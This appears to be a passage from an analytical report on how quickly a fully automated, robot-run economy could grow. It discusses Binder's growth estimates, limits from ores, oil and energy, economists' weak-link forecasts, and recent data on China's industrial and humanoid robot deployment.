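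The comparison also cannot show that each country could grow alone, because the model leaves out foreign trade and assumes that each country makes everything it needs. Denmark comes out at 0.53, almost level with the United States, although it has about 6 million people and buys many of its machines abroad. That figure is for an economy that uses Danish production methods and has a full set of industries, which Denmark lacks.

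Neither China nor South Korea is among the 18 countries. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data, but expects a somewhat faster rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital. If so, China would have production methods better suited to rapid growth as well as the world's largest industrial base.

### Ore for a larger economy

The tables describe an economy that gets its ore from today's mines, but a much larger economy would have to use poorer deposits. Halving the ore grade, the share of metal in the rock, means digging and crushing twice as much rock per tonne of metal, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that the capital a mine needs rises in inverse proportion to the grade.

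Iron, the main material of a fast-growing economy, would hardly limit growth. The worst ores contain about half as much iron as the best, so mines would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne even if the economy were ten times its present size. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, is similar.

Copper is harder to supply because the ore being mined has already fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take roughly another 800 million tonnes.

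| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest copper ore in use | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming grains that a mill can separate, so extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The last row of the table is already close to this threshold, and it may be too optimistic. If copper use rose in proportion to the economy, a tenfold expansion would take another 7.2 billion tonnes, but the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are estimated at 5 to 6 billion.

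An economy growing that fast would therefore have to use much less copper per machine, and aluminium could replace it in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, which is why most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. These penalties are small, so a copper shortage would probably affect the choice of materials more than the rate of growth.

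Some rarer metals would be harder to supply. Dysprosium helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat, and comes mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. It always occurs with other rare earths, so mines might have to process 50 to 100 times the mass of the dysprosium they produce. If the economy were ten times as large, each tonne would require about seven times as much capital. Motors can work without dysprosium, but they would have weaker magnets or a different design.

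None of this slows the model's economy much. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital, growth under wartime staffing would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. But the estimates only cover expansion up to tenfold, which yearly doubling would reach in a little over three years. They support a few years of very fast growth but don't show what would happen after that.

### Oil, and the cost of doing without it

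Oil and gas matter far more because they form by far the largest part of the mining sector. If they needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would fall to 0.23. Oil would also run short first. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover another 1,500 billion. About 500 billion of the barrels used so far went into building the factories, roads and equipment that exist today.

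Building three more sets of that capital, for an economy four times as large, would take another 1,500 billion barrels. That is all the oil that is left, with none for transport, heating or chemicals during the build-out. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes some of those uses, doubling the economy takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels and a fivefold expansion is impossible. The practical limit is therefore closer to two or three times today's economy.

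Natural gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. To keep doubling, the economy would therefore have to switch to electricity from other sources, which need more capital. The next table gives growth rates under wartime staffing, assuming that robots and computing are at their expected cost and everything is reinvested. The rates do not account for construction lags.

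| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four-hour batteries at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

These figures make the main results look somewhat optimistic. The row with costlier mining and fuel is meant to cover the change to a renewable grid, but its growth rate of 0.70 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 calculated here for solar and nuclear power. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries and reinvested half its output would take about three years to double, even without construction lags. Binder has also acknowledged that four hours of battery storage would not last through a night.

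Doubling every three years would still make an economy ten times larger within a decade. But a country that could keep burning gas and coal might grow nearly twice as fast as one that could not or would not, and that difference matters in a contest between states.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar figure in 2025, a year before Binder's calculation, estimating that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest more vaguely that output could double "every few years or even months".

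Davidson and Hadshar place the robot factories in the second of three stages:

- AI directs human workers. People still do the physical work, but they follow expert instructions at every step. Physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the human workers, and the factories copy themselves about once a year.
- Very small machines build things almost atom by atom. By analogy with living cells, which copy themselves quickly, such machines might double in days or weeks.

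Binder's calculation covers only the second stage and holds technology fixed. In Davidson and Hadshar's account, technology keeps improving, so growth is superexponential: the growth rate rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect this. Twice as many factories would make twice as many robots and computer chips, and if the additional AI made production even slightly more efficient, output would more than double.

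The order of the stages matters for small states. While AI directs human workers, a large workforce is still an advantage, perhaps a greater one than now, because AI could turn unskilled workers into useful technicians. If that stage increased output tenfold, populous countries would gain the most in absolute terms before robots made their workers less important. The third stage is much more speculative than the other two, and nobody has built the machines it requires.

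### Production methods for an economy without workers

Binder's own reason for expecting faster growth is that American production methods suit a country where labour is expensive and interest rates are low. Many of these methods would be wasteful if robots made labour cheap and capital could double within a year. The third part of his series estimates how much faster the economy could grow if firms chose their methods again, using only present or past technology.

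Binder is most confident about the removal of everything that exists for the sake of human workers, such as offices, canteens, payroll departments and driver's cabs. If robots also built factories as quickly as today's fastest crews, the growth rate would reach 0.88 a year, and the economy would double in about nine and a half months.

Firms could also speed up growth by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubled every year would grow about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine designed to last that long would do almost all of its work when it was a negligible part of the total. Growth would also be faster if firms ran average plants to the standard of good ones and replaced labour-saving machinery with more robots. All four changes together give a growth rate of about 1.28 per year, or a doubling in six and a half months.

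These later additions rest on weaker evidence. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment by making it less durable, and no measurements support those estimates. The estimate for labour-saving machinery extrapolates from evidence on small wage changes to a world in which robots cost about 8% as much as workers.

Historical data are a better test. Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate from American tables going back to 1947 and found that it had more than halved since then. Factories had replaced workers with machines, so each dollar of output needed more capital. A steel mill from 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but if robots did the work of the fifty, the old mill would be the better investment.

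Binder also calculated growth using the cheapest method for each of 97 goods, chosen from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. With the other savings included, the growth rate reached 1.7 to 1.8 a year, which doubles the economy in about five months. Overall, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. The real doubling time would probably be longer, because this estimate leaves out consumption and he did not redo the estimates for ores and fuels with the new methods.

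If older, labour-intensive methods grow faster once robots supply the labour, as the historical result suggests, rich countries' lead in labour-saving machinery would be worth less than it is now. A country with simple factories and many robots might then be at little disadvantage. Binder could not find tables for developing countries that were detailed enough to test this.

Construction lags also limit the gains from faster methods. If each machine went to work immediately, the number of machines might grow at a rate of 1 per year. With a half-year delay before each one starts work, the rate falls to 0.70. Making the machines twice as productive then raises the rate to 1.13, rather than doubling it to 1.41. The more productive the machines become, the more the delay determines the growth rate.

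### Energy payback as a speed limit

Energy sets a longer-term limit, which the fourth part of the series examines. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than one-tenth per day, doubling about every seven days, even if nothing else needed energy.

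If the American economy ran entirely on solar electricity, power generation would have a payback time of 1.57 years with today's technology. This would cap growth at 0.64 a year, or a doubling every 13 months, and the other sectors would lower the rate to 0.48. Power generation limits growth more than any other sector, while steel and machine tools could expand many times faster.

Much of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last 25 years. Binder designed a system to last only one year. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and roll out over the ground. Their light-absorbing layer is perovskite, a crystal that is cheap to make but breaks down outdoors. The system stores energy in iron-air batteries, which charge by turning rust into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust again.

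With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the design would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The factories that make the panels and cables also take energy to build, and materials take time to move through them. With both included, the energy system could double in about 16 days. Other versions of the design could double in 9 to 23 days.

This result shows that energy need not limit the economy to yearly doubling for ever, but not that the economy could double every two weeks. The design depends on perovskite panels that nobody yet makes at the necessary scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Vehicles, robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and any of them could be slower than the energy system. If everything else were still made with today's methods, even free energy would speed up the economy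 only modestly, raising the growth rate in the fossil-fuelled version of the model from 1.15 to about 1.5.

### The assumption of full automation

Every growth rate here depends on AI and robots being able to do all the work of making more factories at roughly the assumed cost, which the tables cannot test. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and it concedes that this "may be right".

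Self-replicating industry needs machines that can do construction, manufacturing, mining and power generation, but not robot doctors or babysitters. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could do this physical work too, because many remote jobs already require predicting and controlling movement. He points out that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook. These examples suggest that mechanical hands are good enough for skilled work when a capable mind controls them.

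These examples support the claim that better control would make robots far more useful. They are weaker evidence on speed and cost, because a person using a manipulator or a hook usually works more slowly than a person with two hands. The model assumes that robots do as much work per hour as people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person", but adds that the robots were improving quickly.

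Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. His assessment is fair, because the calculation doesn't estimate the probability that a fully automated economy will exist. It does make it hard to argue that such an economy would still grow at 3% a year, since the model includes the delays, ores and fuels that might hold it back, and none of them slows growth nearly that much.

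The model is also least reliable where one difficult industry could delay all the others, and advanced chips are the most likely example. Every robot needs computing, and a chip plant takes years to build. Because the capital data cover only broad groups, the model uses the same capital needs per dollar of output for chip plants as for the rest of the electronics industry. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, since they are a small part of the total and factories could use older, simpler designs for many purposes, but he has not studied the question in detail. If chip production could double only every three years, the rest of the economy could grow faster for a while by using fewer chips per machine, but would then have to slow to the same rate.

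## The first doublings: getting there from today's US economy

Today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to grow at its maximum rate. It can't switch at once, because the machines for new machine-tool factories have to come from today's small machine-tool industry. So if AGI and capable robots arrived tomorrow, the first few years would go largely into changing what the economy makes.

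### The seed investment

Binder starts with a simple model. Suppose investors set up an autonomous sector in which robots do all the work. It reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at a rate g. The rest of the economy, whose yearly output Y stays constant, also sends it a share s of that output each year in the form of machines, steel and electricity. The capital of the autonomous sector then changes at the rate

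dK/dt = gK + sY

and if it starts from nothing, after t years it amounts to

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let k be the capital-output ratio, the dollars of capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year. The country's total output has doubled when the autonomous sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K = kY. Solving for t gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

The United States puts about 13% of its GDP into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. Most of the rest is consumer goods and services that an autonomous factory couldn't use, so 13% is a rough upper limit for s. Binder finds that the economy would double in about five years if s were 13%, and in about twelve years if s were only 0.1%. The table shows similar results for k = 3 and two growth rates.

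| Share of GDP invested each year | Years to double at g = 0.6 | Years to double at g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

The size of the seed investment has little effect on the timeline because the autonomous sector soon builds most of its own capital. With a seed one-tenth the size, the sector must grow another tenfold, which takes 3.8 years at a growth rate of 0.6 per year. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 therefore adds only eight years, while halving the growth rate adds ten years if the seed is small.

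The size of the seed, however, matters a great deal for the ranking of states. K is proportional to sY at every date, so if two countries start together and grow at the same rate, K stays ten times as large in the one that invests ten times as much. A state with 1% of America's GDP that invested 13% of its own GDP could match today's American output in about twelve years. But if the United States had invested the same share from the same date, its autonomous sector would be a hundred times larger than the smaller state's.

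The model is also optimistic about growth from a small seed, because it assumes that a tiny autonomous sector can grow as fast as a large one and that the old economy can supply whatever mix of goods the sector needs. Binder's second model drops the supply assumption.

### The transition, sector by sector

Binder models the transition with the 2017 input-output tables, simplified to 71 sectors. Each sector can produce only as much as its existing buildings and machines allow. An imaginary planner decides how much of this capacity to use and where to add more. Households still receive everything they consume today, and foreign trade stays at its current level.

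The planner aims for the mix of industries that grows fastest. A different goal would hardly change the path. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, whether the final goal is electricity, shoes or something else, the best plan over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing mix first and switch to the desired product near the end. This is similar to a driver taking the motorway on a long journey, even if it means a detour.

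Sectors grow at very different speeds during the transition. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since today's output is tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Every other sector depends on energy, so energy output is probably the best single measure of the economy's size.

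| Years until energy output reaches | Labour is free | Robots and computing at expected cost | The same, with wartime staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Paying for robots and computing delays the first doubling by about two months, while running every plant around the clock brings it forward by almost two years. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its maximum growth rate.

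With wartime staffing, the model has about 20 million robots by year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, or little more than 1% of the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the American economy. Binder checks the robot numbers against an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, based on the supply of components. Epoch found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. The two estimates are compatible, but both describe what industry could do and neither is a forecast.

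Construction lags and consumption lengthen the transition. Each cell in the next table shows the number of years until energy output doubles, then the number until it quadruples, again under wartime staffing.

| Share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| Up to 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
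| Up to 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / more than 10 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

A government that forced its people to save more would gain little at this stage. Raising reinvestment from 50% to 100% shortens the first doubling by only about two months, and anything above 70% makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Saving more would help later, once those industries were large. Scrapping old capital would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials, because most of the surplus is in housing, shops and hospitals that people are using.

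The first doubling could take longer than estimated, because the model leaves out the time it would take investors to react and robot crews to learn construction. But the model also starts from today's economy, and industry may already have moved towards automation and capital goods by the time AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

The model covers only the United States. A country that already makes a lot of machinery and metal should get through the transition faster, while one that lacks these industries would have to import machines when everyone else wanted them too. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories than before the boom. That would add to the early advantage of populous countries.

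### Tasks that machines cannot do

Both models assume that machines can do every industrial task. Many economists doubt that an economy would grow so fast if even a few tasks still needed people. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links, because the slowest one holds back everything else.

Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and an infinite amount of one can't replace a missing other. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If AI did some tasks infinitely well, those tasks accounted for a share c of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

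(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and automating all of it would raise output by just under a fifth. Even if machines did 95% of all tasks infinitely well, output would be only 3.6 times as high.

In these results, every worker stays in the same job. In Binder's case, where one task in twenty is left for humans, workers would move to that task. Suppose a product requires 20 tasks and a factory has 100 workers, five on each task. If each worker can do one task a day, the factory makes five products a day. Now suppose robots take over 19 of the tasks and can do them in any quantity. All 100 workers move to the last task, and the factory makes 100 products a day, 20 times as many as before.

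The example assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). With σ at 0.3 and workers able to move freely, Jones and Tonetti's own equations give an even larger gain of 72-fold (20 times 3.6), starting from an economy in which people do everything. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether released workers could do the remaining tasks. The gain would be close to Binder's figure or above it if anyone could learn the last task in a month, but closer to 3.6-fold if that task needed a rare skill that AI could neither supply nor teach.

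Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings and would take roughly a decade on Binder's timetable, so engineers would have about that long to automate the last task.

Which tasks still need people also matters. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may be needed for decades to help a patient with dementia through a confused night, run a kindergarten class, negotiate a delicate business deal, play professional sports or rewire a renovated building. Only the rewiring is industrial work, and an economy expanding this fast would mostly construct new buildings, which engineers could design for robots to wire. The other tasks would hold back GDP, which includes care and entertainment, much more than they would hold back the production of steel or drones.

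Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe such an economy, in which machines build machines without human help but consumer goods and services still need people. If consumption is proportional to K^α × L^(1−α), where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers, it grows only α times as fast as the stock of machines. With α at one-third and machines growing at 0.6 a year, consumption would grow at 0.2. A state could therefore build enormous industrial capacity while its people's living standards rose much more slowly. But if mining, construction or machine repair contained a task that robots could not do, the weak-link argument would apply fully to heavy industry.

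### Chips

Advanced chips are the most serious candidate for an industrial bottleneck, because each new plant depends on a long chain of specialised suppliers that money alone may not speed up. Binder, writing online as djbinder, replies that an industry can make up for long lead times by building more plants in advance. If the economy is growing at 0.6 a year and a chip plant takes three years to build, builders must start enough plants to supply an economy about six times the present size. That is affordable if chips remain a small part of the economy.

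This works better once growth is under way than at the start. No plant begun after AGI arrived would open in the first three years, so the first robots would have to share the output of plants that already existed or were nearly finished.

Whether that would be enough depends on how much computing a robot needs. If a robot needs as much as the central estimate for a human brain, one server could control about 30 robots working around the clock. Twenty million robots would then need about 670,000 servers, which would cost about $280 billion including their data centres. The upper end of the plausible range is a hundred times higher, which would raise the cost to $28 trillion, close to a year of American GDP. djbinder accepts that very inefficient AI would slow growth considerably, but expects this to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling. He is probably right about the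 long run, but the first doubling could easily take several years longer if robots needed ten or a hundred times more computing than he assumes.

### Adoption, regulation and demand

New technologies often spread slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its desert races for them. Binder answers that AI workers would arrive more like skilled labourers than a new kind of machine, and that businesses and consumers have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. He thinks a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050.

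For most of those 20 years, self-driving cars could not drive well enough to replace human drivers, so they support Jones less than they seem to. They are better evidence that the last part of a task can be hard to automate. Electricity is stronger evidence for Jones, because factories had to be rebuilt around it, and much of an autonomous economy would also have to be built from scratch. But Binder's transition model already includes that construction.

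A delay of a few years may matter little to the world but decide which countries lead. If industry doubles every year, a country that adopts robots three years late would have an eighth as much industry, relative to its rival, as it would have had by adopting them on time. The gap would open slowly, because three years into the transition the leader's energy output would still be less than double today's on most of Binder's assumptions. A rival would get an earlier warning by watching machinery and metal production.

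Regulation could cause similar delays. Governments might restrict robots to protect jobs or the environment, or because they feared the AI that controls them. Binder thinks regulation could slow the build-out but not prevent it everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States abstained, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country. According to a summary of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, competition would make restraint unstable.

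This is a good reason to expect self-replicating industry somewhere, but a weaker reason to expect it in any particular small country. A permissive state would still need AI, chips and the first machines, and larger states might refuse to sell them. Binder mentions that the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's AI model, led the US government to temporarily restrict its export within days of its release.

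Consumer demand could also limit growth, since people would not want twice as many cars every year. But for the first few doublings, most of the buyers would be other factories, which would need steel and machines to expand. Consumers are also far from having everything they want. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

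However, people need income to buy what they want, and many would lose their wages to robots. Without redistribution, much of the demand would have to come from governments and the robots' owners. A government in an arms race could buy almost any quantity of output, so weak consumer demand would limit a military build-up less than it would limit civilian growth.

### What economists forecast

The lowest forecasts come from economists who assume AI automates a limited set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of the assumptions and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by less than 1% on the first estimate and about 7% on the second.

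Binder objects that a forecast as low as Acemoglu's in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 level for a decade. The objection is strong, because AI has already passed that level. By August 2026 it was producing original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Neither achievement is much evidence of how soon robots will be able to build a steel mill, but an estimate that excludes them can't be a good guide to the 2030s.

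Jones and Tonetti do allow AI to improve. In their model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. They run it at two speeds:

- If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant 2%.
- If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. An infinite income is impossible, of course, and means only that the model has broken down by then.

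In May 2026, Jones presented a newer version of the fast case, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. At that rate, the economy would double in under six years. This is still far slower than Binder's yearly doubling, but it would transform the ranking of states if only some of them achieved it. Jones expects the large gains only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from his work, while accepting that AI may advance rapidly and cause major changes.

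The slow case depends on a historical pace that is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate what share of tasks machines did in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". By their figures, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. Even with accurate data, a model fitted to the past would miss a sudden change such as the arrival of AGI.

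Economists who assume full automation reach conclusions much closer to Binder's. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth. If land and other natural resources were fixed in supply and received 5% of income, and technology improved at 1% a year, full automation would raise long-run growth from about 1.5% a year to 20%, for a doubling time of three and a half years. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that an economy with AGI would eventually automate all the work essential for growth. People might keep some of the other work, but output would grow with the supply of computing, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

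Research could add to this growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other fields. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. However, Trammell and Korinek think that automating research without automating production might not be enough for explosive growth.

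*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the dispute to weak links. Weak links do explain the low forecasts, but the two sides agree more than their forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once machines can do every task. Their slow case differs from Binder's mainly because full automation arrives generations later, whereas Binder assumes it from the first day and asks how long construction would take. His four to five years therefore start at full automation, and none of these models can predict when that will happen.

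That date might also differ between countries. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn new tasks from the data that production generates. In the model, accumulating data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but accumulating both gives runaway growth, because more machines generate more data and more data lets machines do more of the work. If robots learn industrial tasks this way, a country with many robots already at work could automate the remaining tasks sooner, unless its rivals could buy or copy what its robots had learned.

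## China's robot industry: how much of a robot factory robots can build

No country has self-replicating industry, but China has gone furthest in filling its factories with robots. It installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and makes nearly all humanoids. Its experience shows how fast the number of robots is growing and how much of the work of building them still needs people.

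### Industrial robots installed and in use

An industrial robot is usually a mechanical arm that welds, lifts or places parts by repeating movements an engineer has programmed. The International Federation of Robotics counts them every year. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, gives these figures for new robots, except the EU's 11% fall, which comes from Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*.

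| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| European Union | about 60,000 | −11% |
| of which Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| World | about 600,000 | +11% |

China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54% of the world's new robots, and its share has since risen to 59%. It had 2,027,000 robots in use at the end of 2024, according to China Daily's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025). IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts that at about 4.5 times Japan's stock. South Korea still has about seven times as many robots per factory worker as China, because China has far more factory workers than any other country.

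China's electronics factories installed the most robots in 2025, at 96,400, but installations grew fastest in metal and machinery, rising 44% to 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). This mix matters because, in Binder's calculation, machinery is one of the industries that must expand most before an economy can grow at its maximum rate. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, slightly less than the year before, because foreign makers' sales grew faster.

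### How fast the number of robots doubles

The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, to 5 million. It has slightly more than doubled over the past seven years, and at the 2025 rate it would double again in about eight.

China's robot stock is growing faster than the rest of the world's. If China scrapped no robots in 2025, the 354,000 it installed increased its stock by 17%, a rate that would double it in 4.3 years. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 robots that year, but their stock rose by only about 410,000, so they must have retired about 4% of it. If China retired the same share, its stock grew by 13% and would double in 5.5 years. Outside China, the same assumption gives growth of about 5.5% and a doubling time of 13 years.

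This growth is much slower than Binder's estimate of a one-year doubling time. If China's roughly 2.3 million robots doubled every year, it would have about 75 million after five years, compared with 4 to 5 million at its present growth rate. The gap will probably widen, because the federation expects Chinese installations to grow by only 5 to 10% a year until 2029, more slowly than the stock has been growing.

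The two doubling times measure different things, however. Binder's is for a whole economy, whereas a country can double its robots without building a new factory, by replacing workers with them. Today's slow growth is therefore weak evidence against his estimate, which depends on robots that can do far more than repeat a programmed movement. But it does show that nothing like an industrial explosion has begun, even in China.

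### Humanoids: makers, prices and uses

Humanoids are closer to the general-purpose worker Binder has in mind, and their numbers are growing much faster, though from a tiny base. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the number a year earlier. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives the firm's figures for the third quarter, when shipments passed 16,000. The quarterly numbers below are calculated from market shares.

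| Maker | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Booster Robotics | not in the top five | about 850 |
| Leju Robotics | 650 | not in the top five |

All six are Chinese. Their American rivals Figure AI and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

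Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) found estimates for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. But the estimates all show very fast growth. A fourfold rise in a year means doubling every six months. The third quarter was about 45% above the average quarter in the first half, which suggests that the doubling time has since lengthened to about eight months.

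Humanoid prices have fallen a long way. Unitree's list prices run from $4,900 for its smallest model to $29,900 for its H2, and the 5,215 humanoids it sold in 2025 cost about $25,000 on average. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), or at most about $31,000 for each humanoid it shipped. UBTech's full-size factory robots brought in about $96,000 each, including services. Many buyers therefore already pay close to the $30,000 that Binder forecast for a mass-produced humanoid, but the machines they get can do very little of a factory worker's job.

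Most buyers don't want humanoid robots for factory work. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19% to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a different count, with over 70% going to industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" could include robots rented for theme park shows. By Counterpoint's figures, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while China alone installs over forty times as many industrial robots in the same time.

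### How much of the work robots do

Robotic arms already help make other robots, and several companies want robots to do more of this work. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a plant run by Agile Robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure AI both plan production lines that use robots.

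Building humanoid robots still takes a lot of human work. Agility Robotics, for example, plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its American humanoid factory. The plant makes roughly 150 to 500 robots a year and has a target of 10,000. Even if it meets that target, it will make only 20 robots a year per employee, not counting the people at other factories who make the motors, gears and sensors it buys.

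Robots can do some tasks on such a line much better than others. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots in February 2026 on specific tasks, several of which resemble steps in building a robot.

| Step in building a robot | Closest task with evidence | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Welding frames, placing components | The same work in car and electronics plants | Routine for programmed arms |
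| Bringing parts to the line | Picking mixed items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliable, close to human speed |
| Plugging in accessible cables | Battery connectors at CATL, a Chinese battery maker | 99% reliable at human speed, according to CATL |
| Wiring a cramped interior | Connecting cables inside a desktop computer | No robot had attempted the whole task |
| Fitting small parts precisely | Inserting keys, earphones and shoelaces | Typically three to five times slower than a person, often unreliable |
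| Assembling many different parts | Building flat-pack furniture | A robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing |

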